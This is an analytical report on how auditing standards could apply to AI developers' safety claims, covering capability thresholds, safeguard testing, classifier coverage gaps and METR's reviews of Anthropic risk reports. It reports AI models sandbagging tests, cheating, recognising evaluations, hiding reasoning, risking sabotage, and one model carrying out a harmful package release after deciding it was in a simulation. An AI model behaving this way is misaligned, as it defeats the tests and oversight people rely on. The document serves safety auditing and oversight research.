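Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing accounting estimates, the auditor obtains evidence about whether each material estimate is reasonable according to the accounting rules, using the same three approaches as ISSA 5000. The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened. A difference means last year's accounts were wrong only if the estimate was unreasonable given what management knew or should have known at the time. AUASB refers auditors of forecasts to the Australian version of ISA 540 for guidance on assessing assumptions, but doesn't let them give the same level of assurance.

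ISA 540 shows that speculative evidence does not always prevent a positive opinion, but the comparison with AI has limits. The auditor gives an opinion on the bank's accounts as a whole, not a separate one on the 2%. Accounting rules specify what the bank must estimate and how. The bank can also calculate a loss rate from thousands of past loans, whereas an AI developer has released a few dozen models at most and has no record of catastrophes.

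### Controls as a model for safeguards

ISAE 3402 is the closest precedent for the claim "our safeguards are sufficient". Companies often pay an outside firm to run their payroll or store their data, and mistakes at that firm can cause errors in their financial statements. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor examines the firm's controls and reports to its customers and their auditors. A type 1 report gives reasonable assurance that the firm has described its system fairly and that its controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report covers a period, often six months or a year, and also gives reasonable assurance that the controls operated effectively throughout it.

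The firm states its control objectives, for example that only authorised staff can change pay rates. The design of its controls is "suitable" if the firm has identified the risks that threaten each objective, and if the controls, operating as described, would provide reasonable assurance that those risks won't prevent the firm from achieving it. The auditor also considers whether the objectives are reasonable in the circumstances. Part of the opinion is therefore about what would happen if the controls worked as described, and auditors routinely give that part in positive form.

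An AI developer could, in the same way, replace the claim that its safeguards are sufficient with the objective that customers without special permission cannot get detailed help with making a biological weapon. It would then list the threats to that objective, such as jailbreaks, stolen passwords and routes that bypass the classifiers, and match controls to each. An auditor could examine whether the controls would deal with the listed threats and whether they ran all year.

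The gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage for contractors shows why the period matters. To conclude whether the classifiers operated from May 2025 to April 2026, an auditor would have had to test traffic from the whole period. A random sample could still have missed the contractors. If they had produced 1% of the traffic (an invented figure), a random sample of 60 conversations would have had only a 45% chance of including any of theirs. The auditor would have needed to list every route to the model and sample each one.

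A payroll firm's problems are mostly familiar, and employees tend to notice when their pay is wrong. An AI developer faces attackers who look for methods it hasn't listed, and a successful attack may go unnoticed. A type 2 report also includes a warning not to assume that controls that worked last year will work next year. An auditor could therefore follow this model to give reasonable assurance that safeguards met stated objectives between January and June, but not that they will be sufficient in July.

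An older American example is even closer to a safety framework. Some defence contractors adopted six principles of business ethics and agreed to complete a yearly questionnaire about their policies. The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* reproduces guidance, first issued in 1987, for accountants whom a contractor hires to check its answers. The accountant gathers evidence that the policies existed and operated during the year, but must state in the report that they give no opinion on how far employees obeyed the ethics code or the company obeyed procurement law.

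The accountant still has to make some judgments about sufficiency. In one model report, a contractor claims to have an appropriate way of telling employees what happened after they reported misconduct. It mainly circulates newspaper articles and press releases about violations that companies had voluntarily reported to the government. The accountant takes exception to the contractor's answer because this method is insufficient: employees would never hear about reports that did not have to go to a government agency. The accountant could make this judgment because the question specified what the mechanism was for. For the same reason, an auditor could more easily assess an answer to "Do your safeguards cover everyone who uses the model?" than one to "Are your safeguards sufficient?", which doesn't specify what the safeguards should achieve.

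### The ban on solvency opinions

In a leveraged buyout, a buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money. If the debt leaves the company insolvent, a court may later set aside the lender's claims or rank them behind those of other creditors. Some lenders therefore asked accountants to confirm in writing that the borrower was solvent. Guidance from 1988, which the PCAOB reproduces, forbids accountants from giving any form of assurance that a borrower is not insolvent when it takes on the debt, that it does not have unreasonably small capital, or that it can pay its debts as they fall due. The ban covers examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures.

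The guidance gives legal reasons for this, although at first sight it seems to support the argument that nobody can vouch for the future. Federal bankruptcy law and various state laws define these terms differently, and courts interpret them, so accountants have no suitable criteria. Lenders' concerns are also legal, and accountants generally cannot settle them.

Two of the three forbidden statements are mainly about the borrower's condition when it takes on the debt. Yet the same accountant may examine the borrower's cash-flow forecast for the same lender and give a positive opinion that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the forecast. American accountants can thus give positive opinions on some predictions but no assurance on some present conditions. A lack of criteria explains the ban better than the difficulty of prediction does, since accountants have criteria for those predictions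 but not for those conditions.

"Acceptable risk", like "unreasonably small capital", describes a quantity relative to a limit that nobody has specified. People who want assurance on either are often hoping to pass a difficult decision to someone else. An auditor who followed the solvency rule would give no assurance on whether a developer's risk was acceptable until a law or a recognised standard defined the term.

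### Reasonable on a given date

These cases suggest that Premise 3 is plausible only because "error" can mean either that the assumption turns out to be false or that the auditor was wrong to call it reasonable. An opinion that the assumption will come true would be wrong if the assumption turned out to be false, but an opinion that it was reasonable on 15 January is wrong only if it was unreasonable on that date. The auditor can reduce the risk of misjudging its reasonableness with evidence available on 15 January.

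A life insurer, for example, may assume that 1% of a large group of customers will die in the next year. With decades of records for similar people, an auditor could be almost certain that this assumption was reasonable, even though an unforeseen epidemic could double the number of deaths.

Evidence from the time can refute an auditor's opinion even when later events cannot, which answers the objection that such an opinion is worthless and makes the auditor's job too easy. In the defence-contract example, anybody who checked for new contracts would have found none. A long series of opinions can also be compared with events. If most of the assumptions that an auditor called reasonable turned out to be false in the same direction, readers would have good grounds to distrust the auditor.

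A more serious difficulty is that incompatible assumptions can both be reasonable. One expert might expect a model to stay below a threshold until January, while another expects users to push it over by November. If the evidence is consistent with both views, an auditor could truthfully give a positive opinion on either. The developer would ask for an opinion on the January date, and readers would not learn that the November date had equally good support. The auditor could address this by stating the range of assumptions the evidence supports and where the developer's assumption falls within it.

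### Opinions that depend on a hypothetical assumption

An auditor can sometimes give a useful opinion by setting the hardest assumption aside. A projection includes at least one hypothetical assumption, and an American accountant who examines it gives an opinion on whether the other assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the projection if the hypothetical one holds. In the PCAOB's example, a company wants a loan to expand its factory. The accountant concludes that the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the projection "assuming the granting of the requested loan", and gives no opinion on whether the bank will grant it. IFAC provides similar wording for ISAE 3400, but in the negative form.

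A safety claim can have the same structure. An auditor examining the claim "if nobody steals the model's weights, our safeguards will prevent serious misuse" would assess the safeguards but not the likelihood of theft. Readers who forget the condition will think the opinion covers more than it does. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody steals the weights, and the safeguards have a 99% chance of working if nobody does. The chance of both is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. The risk of failure could therefore be about 11%, even though the claim the auditor examined had only a 1% chance of failing.

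Developers could also abuse conditions by assuming away a serious concern. For example, a developer could write, "Assuming that the model did not deliberately underperform on our tests, it is below the threshold," when deliberate underperformance is one of the main things a reader might worry about. The rule against clearly unrealistic assumptions offers some protection.

The American rules also restrict who may receive a projection. Only people negotiating directly with the company should use it, because they can question the company about the assumptions. The public can't do this, so a company may publish a projection only as a supplement to a forecast. By analogy, a developer could give a conditional safety claim and the auditor's opinion on it to an insurer or a government agency. The developer could include the claim in a public risk report only alongside a statement of what it expects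 to happen, including whether it expects the weights to stay secure.

### When a positive opinion is possible

No accounting standard lists the conditions for a positive opinion on an assumption, but the cases above suggest five: settled criteria, a track record, a short period, independent evidence and known sensitivity. An auditor assessing the claim "the model will stay below the threshold until our next report" would need to consider all of them.

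The ban on solvency assurance shows the need for settled criteria. For this claim, the threshold has to be precise enough that competent people applying it to the same model would usually reach similar results. The PCAOB allows for some differences of professional judgment, but both it and ISAE 3000 rule out even limited assurance if the criteria are too vague.

An auditor can use a developer's track record to estimate how often its predictions fail, but a track record takes a long time to build. If a developer has made 30 similar, independent predictions and all of them came true, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the underlying failure rate is below about 10%. Bringing that figure down to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. A developer that makes one such prediction in each risk report, every three to six months, would need 7.5 to 15 years to reach 30. It could build a record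 faster by predicting the results of many individual tests, but a good record on test scores would not prove that it could predict real attacks.

How short the period must be depends on the subject. One of the PCAOB's model reports covers a hospital's finances over five years, which may be reasonable for a business with steady demand. But AI capabilities can change when somebody finds a better prompt. If there were a 5% chance each month that a new technique would invalidate the developer's assumption, the chance over six months would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An auditor might therefore be able to give a positive opinion for one month but not for six.

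Independent evidence usually deserves more weight than the developer's own statements. The PCAOB prefers evidence from outside the company to evidence from inside it, and evidence auditors obtain directly to evidence they obtain indirectly. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a test they reran than to a summary of the developer's results. The developer must still do its own work, because a company may not base its claim solely on the auditor's procedures.

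Finally, the auditor needs to know how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. On CoBench, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against the 85% that the company would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. The corrected score would stay below 85% as long as the test understated the model's ability by less than 22.2 points. An auditor would need good evidence that the error was smaller than this, which is easier to obtain than evidence that there was no error. The auditor would also have to test the 85% figure, since a lower one would shrink the margin.

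The table applies these conditions to invented claims. The last column gives the strongest conclusion an auditor could plausibly support with good access.

| Claim | How it fares | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Our classifiers screened all customer traffic from January to June" | A past fact with clear criteria | Reasonable assurance |
| "This model will score below 70% on a named test next month" | Clear criteria and a short period; the developer may have a record of similar predictions | Positive opinion that the prediction has a reasonable basis, if the record is good |
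| "Testers using today's known attacks will succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts next month" | An auditor can repeat the attacks, but new ones fall outside the claim | Positive opinion on the basis for the claim, for those attacks only |
| "The model will stay below the threshold for six months" | A long period for AI, a short record and doubt about what the tests measure | Limited assurance, if the threshold is precise |
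| "If nobody steals the weights, our safeguards will prevent serious misuse" | "Serious" has no definition, and attackers adapt | None until the developer defines "serious"; then conditional limited assurance |
| "The risk of catastrophe is acceptable" | No agreed criteria and no useful record | None |

The claims that could receive a positive opinion are much narrower than a risk report's headline claims. A developer could publish a dozen of them, each with a favourable opinion, without establishing that its model was safe. But auditors could compare these narrow claims with what later happened, and after a few years the developer would have the kind of record needed to support broader claims.

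### The case for refusing any assurance

A cautious accountant might object even to the partial assurance on predictions that the table allows, because readers may take any opinion as an endorsement, however carefully the auditor words it. The solvency guidance, evidently written with a similar danger in mind, bars accountants even from performing agreed-upon procedures on solvency, which involve no overall conclusion. An accountant who performs procedures on other matters for the same loan must state that the report gives no assurance on solvency and does not replace the lender's own inquiries.

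The consequences of error also differ. A bank with hundreds of borrowers can absorb the losses if one in twenty of the forecasts an auditor approves turns out to have had a poor basis, but nobody can spread the risk of a global catastrophe. The auditor also cannot build up a record of opinions on catastrophes, because even a single failure might be unacceptable, and years without one would be weak evidence about a very rare event. More evidence about the company's procedures would solve neither problem. The case for refusing to give assurance on claims about the overall risk of catastrophe is very strong, and limited assurance would be a poor compromise.

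An auditor who refuses to give assurance on a subject may still be able to give an expert opinion on it. The PCAOB makes an exception to the solvency ban for legal disputes, where an accountant may give an expert opinion on whether a company was solvent. It allows this because each side can challenge the accountant's definition and criteria, which a lender reading an assurance report usually cannot do. Experts could discuss a developer's overall risk in a comparable setting, such as a regulator's hearing where critics had access to the evidence and could question both the developer and its reviewers. The experts would give their own judgment without implying that it rested on an agreed standard.

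The objection is weaker for narrow claims, such as whether classifiers ran or whether a prediction about next month's test had a reasonable basis. If auditors refused to examine these, readers would have only the developer's word for things an outsider could have checked.

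## The evidence behind "below the threshold" and "safeguards are sufficient"

Suppose a developer's safety framework sets a threshold of 50% on a 250-task test, and the developer's new model solves 95 tasks, or 38%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is 32% to 44%. The top of the interval is 6 points below the threshold, so the developer announces that the model is below it.

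An auditor could confirm the score by rerunning the test on the released version, and could redo the statistics in a few minutes. But suppose the developer's own specialists think better prompting would add 5 to 15 points, and nobody has tried it. The table adds three possible gains to the score and to both ends of the interval.

| Gain from better prompting | Low end | Central figure | High end |
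|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37% | 43% | 49% |
| 10 points | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| 15 points | 47% | 53% | 59% |

With a gain of 5 points, even the high end stays below the 50% threshold. The central figure reaches the threshold at a gain of 12 points. If every gain between 5 and 15 points were equally likely, there would be a 30% chance of a gain larger than 12. Allowing for the margin of error would raise the chance that the model is really over the threshold to about a third.

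A test of the same kind with 1,000 tasks would narrow the interval to about 35% to 41%, but the conclusion would still depend on the gain from prompting. The developer could publish a correct score and interval without stating what it assumed about that gain.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

An auditor could test the claim by asking a skilled team to spend two weeks improving the prompts, allowing the model several attempts per task, and adding tools. If the score rose to 52%, the claim would be false. If it rose to 45%, the auditor would know that these changes add 7 points, but not how much more another team could gain. The pattern of improvement would help a little, because a team that gained 6 points in the first week and 1 in the second is probably closer to the limit than a team that gained 3 and then 4, though a new technique could raise the score again.

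A model's tools can affect its test results as much as its prompts do. A harness is the software around a model that lets it open files, run programs and check its own work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on a discussion forum, attributes much of the improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 to harnesses rather than better models, and objects that METR tested neither product. If that is right, a test with a plain harness can understate what customers can already do. An auditor should at least find out whether the testers' tools were as good as those customers can buy.

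A model might also fail on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many instances of cheating, which can raise a model's score.

METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The checklist resembles the letter in which a company's management confirms its assumptions to an auditor. It makes someone at the company responsible for the answers, but the answers still come from the company itself. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

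### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic warns in the limitations list of its August risk report that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately underperform. If the model in the example had recognised 30% of the tasks as tests of a dangerous ability and deliberately failed them all, its score of 38% would be consistent with a real ability of about 54% (38 ÷ 0.7), which is over the threshold.

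The worry with behavioural tests is that the model will act better than it otherwise would. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models are misaligned. thezvi replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The reply is persuasive because the assessments are meant to catch dangerously misaligned models, which have the most reason to look for signs of a test.

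Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives quotes the company's account of an incident involving Mythos 5. The model had worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but it "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will confine either its good or its bad behaviour to tests.

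An auditor could compare the model's scores on tasks where its written reasoning mentions a test with its scores on the rest. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would prove little, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The auditor should also check whether the test questions were in the training data. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the model criticised the fact that some evaluations had leaked into training because a mechanism for excluding them had repeatedly failed. A leak can inflate a score, which makes a claim of "below the threshold" more cautious, but it might also teach the model what a test looks like.

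### Whether the tasks stand for the real danger

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A developer could define a threshold by time horizon, but software tasks with checkable answers are only part of a research scientist's work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations,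 and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design results have still improved. METR describes the level of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But nobody can convert those phrases into a distance from a threshold, and different graders might set the bar elsewhere. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. This is a problem for auditors because a threshold for replacing researchers concerns this kind of work much more than work a computer can grade.

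Tests can also overstate ability. OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

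An auditor should be careful if a developer uses those ratios to argue that a model close to the threshold on paper is far below it in practice. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap, and an employee's request may be vague or depend on information the model never received. If so, clearer instructions might close part of the gap without any change to the model. Weak tools make a test understate ability and tidy tasks make it overstate ability, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

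A safety margin of "ten times below the threshold" could also be wide or narrow depending on where it lies on the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

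### Tests that models max out

A low score on a well-designed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability. But once a model passes almost every task, the developer knows only that its ability is near or above the highest level the test measures. If the threshold is above that level, the model could be just short of it or well past it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had already maxed out most of the autonomy tests Anthropic uses for automated research by the time of its February 2026 risk report, so Anthropic based its finding about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements, and ai.rud.is saw "noticeably less conviction" in the company's rating of the risk as low.

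A survey is legitimate evidence, and people who use a model every day may notice things that a test misses. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could hold the opposite view. The respondents also work for the company making the claim. An auditor would want to see the questions, know how Anthropic chose the respondents, and interview some people it did not choose.

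Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. The unreleased Model 2 scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test of diagnosing old research problems. On the company's general capability index, it was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a lead that thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work. An auditor would need to know which measure the developer had chosen before it saw the results.

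METR has had similar trouble with its own tests, as Ajeya Cotra, who works there, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the test had so few tasks hard enough to challenge the model that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That result would not have shown whether the model was above or below a 24-hour threshold.

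The human times in these tests are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model's 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The estimated rate of improvement was much more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Such a test is therefore better for measuring how fast models are improving than for supporting a claim that a particular model is below a fixed threshold.

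Measuring how much faster people work with AI is an alternative, but it has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task.

### How long a result stays valid

A result can go out of date because the developer trains a new model or because customers find better prompts and harnesses for the old one. An auditor should treat these two causes separately, because the developer controls its own training but not what its customers discover.

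An assessment's conclusion can allow for further progress. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated capability trends so that its assessment would cover the next six months of development, provided those trends did not break. This condition is useful because outsiders can watch for a break, though they may recognise one only after some months of data. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its own assessment.

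An informed forecast can quickly become outdated. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She had followed the long-run trend and added a few hours in case it was speeding up. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the previous record-holder, and by 5 March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

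METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If an auditor had allowed for six months of progress at the old rate, that allowance would last three months at twice the rate, and between two and about four and a half months across METR's range. A conclusion about Anthropic's models could therefore be out of date before the company's next risk report.

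The estimate of the rate is hard to check. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Better access would not remove that kind of uncertainty. An auditor can make the conclusion valid for only a short time and, as Brundage and colleagues propose, let it expire early if a key assumption fails, for example if a new harness raises test scores by more than an agreed number of points.

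### No successes in 3,000 attempts

The best possible result of a safeguard test is that no attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds. Suppose a developer hires testers who make 3,000 attempts and fail every time. The developer would like to write that its safeguards are sufficient, or at least that they always work.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 0.1%, this is about 5%. A higher success rate would make that many failures even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

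At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would still produce ten successes on average. The real rate may be much lower, perhaps zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one success in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 failures. Ten successes could be a disaster if each is a complete set of instructions for a weapon, but only a nuisance if each is a partial answer to a question that someone could also answer at a library.

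The auditor would also have to check how the developer identified successes. If the graders noticed only four out of five successes, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%. The bound would change much more if the attempts were not independent.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation treats attacks as independent random draws from a fixed pool, but real attackers learn from their failures, look for the weakest point and tell each other what works.

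The testers' attempts may not have been independent. Suppose they tried 30 methods 100 times each, all without success, and that a given method nearly always works or nearly always fails. Repeating a failed method then adds almost no information, so the developer effectively has 30 results instead of 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the share of such methods that work is about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the bound for 3,000 independent attempts. Even that bound holds only if attackers choose methods at random from the same collection as the testers, but attackers will look for a method that the testers missed.

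Successes would also arrive in clusters. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody finds a method that works, and 1,000 people copy it before the developer reacts, there would be 50 successes a month on average, but 19 months out of 20 would have none. A test in a typical month would give a perfect result, and so would a review of the previous month's incidents.

Developers also change their safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote the rules for what it blocks, trying to avoid both blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. That is a sensible way to release a model early, but 3,000 failed attacks on the first version would not establish how often attacks succeed against the second. An auditor would need to match each test to the version in use at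 the time and ask for new tests after a significant change.

An auditor can make the test more realistic by letting the testers adapt their attacks. They could see the results of each attempt, share ideas and work for several weeks with the same tools as outsiders. The developer could then report that ten experts spent 400 hours each and failed. This claim is factual and more informative than a count of attempts, but it doesn't give a success rate for next month. The auditor could also test how quickly the developer detects and closes a weakness, since in the example above a faster reaction would reduce the number of people who could copy a successful method.

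### Eleven months without a classifier

All these calculations assume that the safeguard is running, but Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. Anthropic put that traffic at about 133 million exchanges in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web. Testers could not have discovered the gap by attacking the ordinary product, however many of their attacks failed, because the classifiers were running on that version.

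The factual part of the claim was wrong. Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was open, and it now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Experts could have debated at length how good the classifiers were without discovering that they were off for the contractors. Other protection was also unreliable, since Anthropic found that many of the vendors supplying the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

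An ordinary audit procedure might have caught the problem. Financial auditors compare independent records of the same activity, such as goods shipped and invoices sent, to find transactions missing from one of them. An auditor could have compared the number of exchanges that Anthropic's models handled with the number that the classifiers screened. Over eleven months, the difference would have averaged about 12 million exchanges a month. The auditor would have needed only access to both counts, not a view on biology or on how much risk is acceptable.

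Anthropic's later search of the conversations also shows the limits of evidence gathered after the event. Claude Sonnet 5 did the search and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Employees read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 test transcripts. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

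If the 30 came from the 378 flagged test transcripts, up to about 9% of the 378, or some 35 transcripts, could contain something concerning even if reviewers found nothing in the 30. A bigger uncertainty is how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. An auditor would want to measure the miss rate by planting known examples, and to have experts read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It may well be right, but it made this judgment from an incomplete record.

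In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks this included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An auditor should draw the same inference, because a control that failed unnoticed for eleven months is evidence about how well the company checks its other controls.

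For the same reason, a developer's statement that it has seen no incidents is only as reliable as its ability to detect them. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the incidents it discusses happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes wider monitoring of its internal agents and new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The company was still building those controls at the time, so an auditor could examine their design but not yet test whether they worked.

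### Putting a number on confidence

The example with the 38% score depended on one uncertain assumption, but a real claim depends on many, and readers may want a single figure for how likely the whole argument is to be sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this figure for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that people could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Its seven components were three claims that rested directly on evidence and four side-claims that justified the steps of the argument.

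For illustration, they gave the three evidence-based claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these by the figures for the side-claims produced an overall confidence of about 20%. Their other method finds the lowest possible confidence by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so the lowest possible confidence was zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the whole case. That leaves 5% of doubt to divide among seven components, or about 0.7% each, so each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences instead of adding the doubts gives almost the same answer. A case with 70 components would need 99.93% for each. They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, particularly for components that involve predictions.

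They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but only multiplication requires it. Adding up the doubts is valid however they are related, because the chance that at least one thing is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. An auditor who doesn't know how the doubts are connected should therefore add them and accept a pessimistic answer.

Suppose the auditor of the model that scored 38% is 95% sure that the testers used the right version, 70% sure that better prompting would add less than 12 points, 90% sure that the model did not hold back, and 80% sure that the tasks represent the real danger. Multiplying these figures gives a 48% chance that all four claims are true, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a minimum of 35%. Removing all doubt about prompting would raise the 48% to 68%, while doing the same for the version would raise it only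 to 50%. The calculation helps the auditor decide what to investigate next, even if nobody trusts the total. Barrett and colleagues recommend setting priorities in a similar way, while also considering how much effort each doubt would take to resolve.

The total deserves little trust because the inputs are mostly opinions. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have failed one time in twenty, people can be 95% confident in the next one. AI developers have no comparable record for most of their safety claims. As a substitute, the paper suggests a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, with language models playing the experts. Outsiders could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over asking the developer's staff. But a repeatable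 procedure can produce the same wrong estimate each time, and models with similar training may share blind spots.

Looking for specific doubts is probably more valuable than estimating their size. The paper includes a checklist of defeaters, its term for reasons an argument might fail. One is circularity, as when a developer cites a test to show that a model lacks an ability but designed the test on the assumption that models lack it. Another is using a key word, such as "uplift", in a stricter sense in the conclusion than in the supporting claims. An auditor can look for both without assigning probabilities. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in the search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

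Some doubts can't be handled this way. A developer can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so its safety case may rely on monitoring after release to catch them. If the monitoring might miss some, someone has to assess the risk from those attacks without knowing what they are. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit the damage from unforeseen attacks.

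A developer could also support its claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, there would be only a 4% chance that both fail. In practice, the arguments may share a weakness. For example, a low test score and a reassuring staff survey would both be misleading if nobody had found the right way to prompt the model.

The developer could instead make a weaker claim and support it better. "This model poses no risk of cyberattacks" is almost impossible to establish, but people might have more confidence in a claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. Someone would still have to decide how much confidence is enough. Car and aircraft standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C specify how rigorous the safety work must be for a given level of risk. Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett and colleagues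 wrote, so developers had to decide for themselves when to stop looking for problems.

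## What outside reviewers have concluded about AI risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are probably the closest thing AI safety has to audit opinions on judgments and predictions. No assurance standard governed the reviews, so METR could choose the form of its conclusions and what evidence to rely on. Like any outside reviewer, it also had to decide when to stop looking for problems.

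### Agreeing with the conclusion

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

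METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) from 20 August to late October. A small team read the unredacted draft of the risk report, an internal Anthropic review of that draft, and some of the evidence behind an earlier finding that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic examined METR's review before publication under a confidentiality agreement but made no changes.

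METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing about misbehaviour may learn to stop writing about it without behaving any better. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR then tried to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Because the earlier question had exposed an error, one interview was weak evidence that the remaining answers were accurate.

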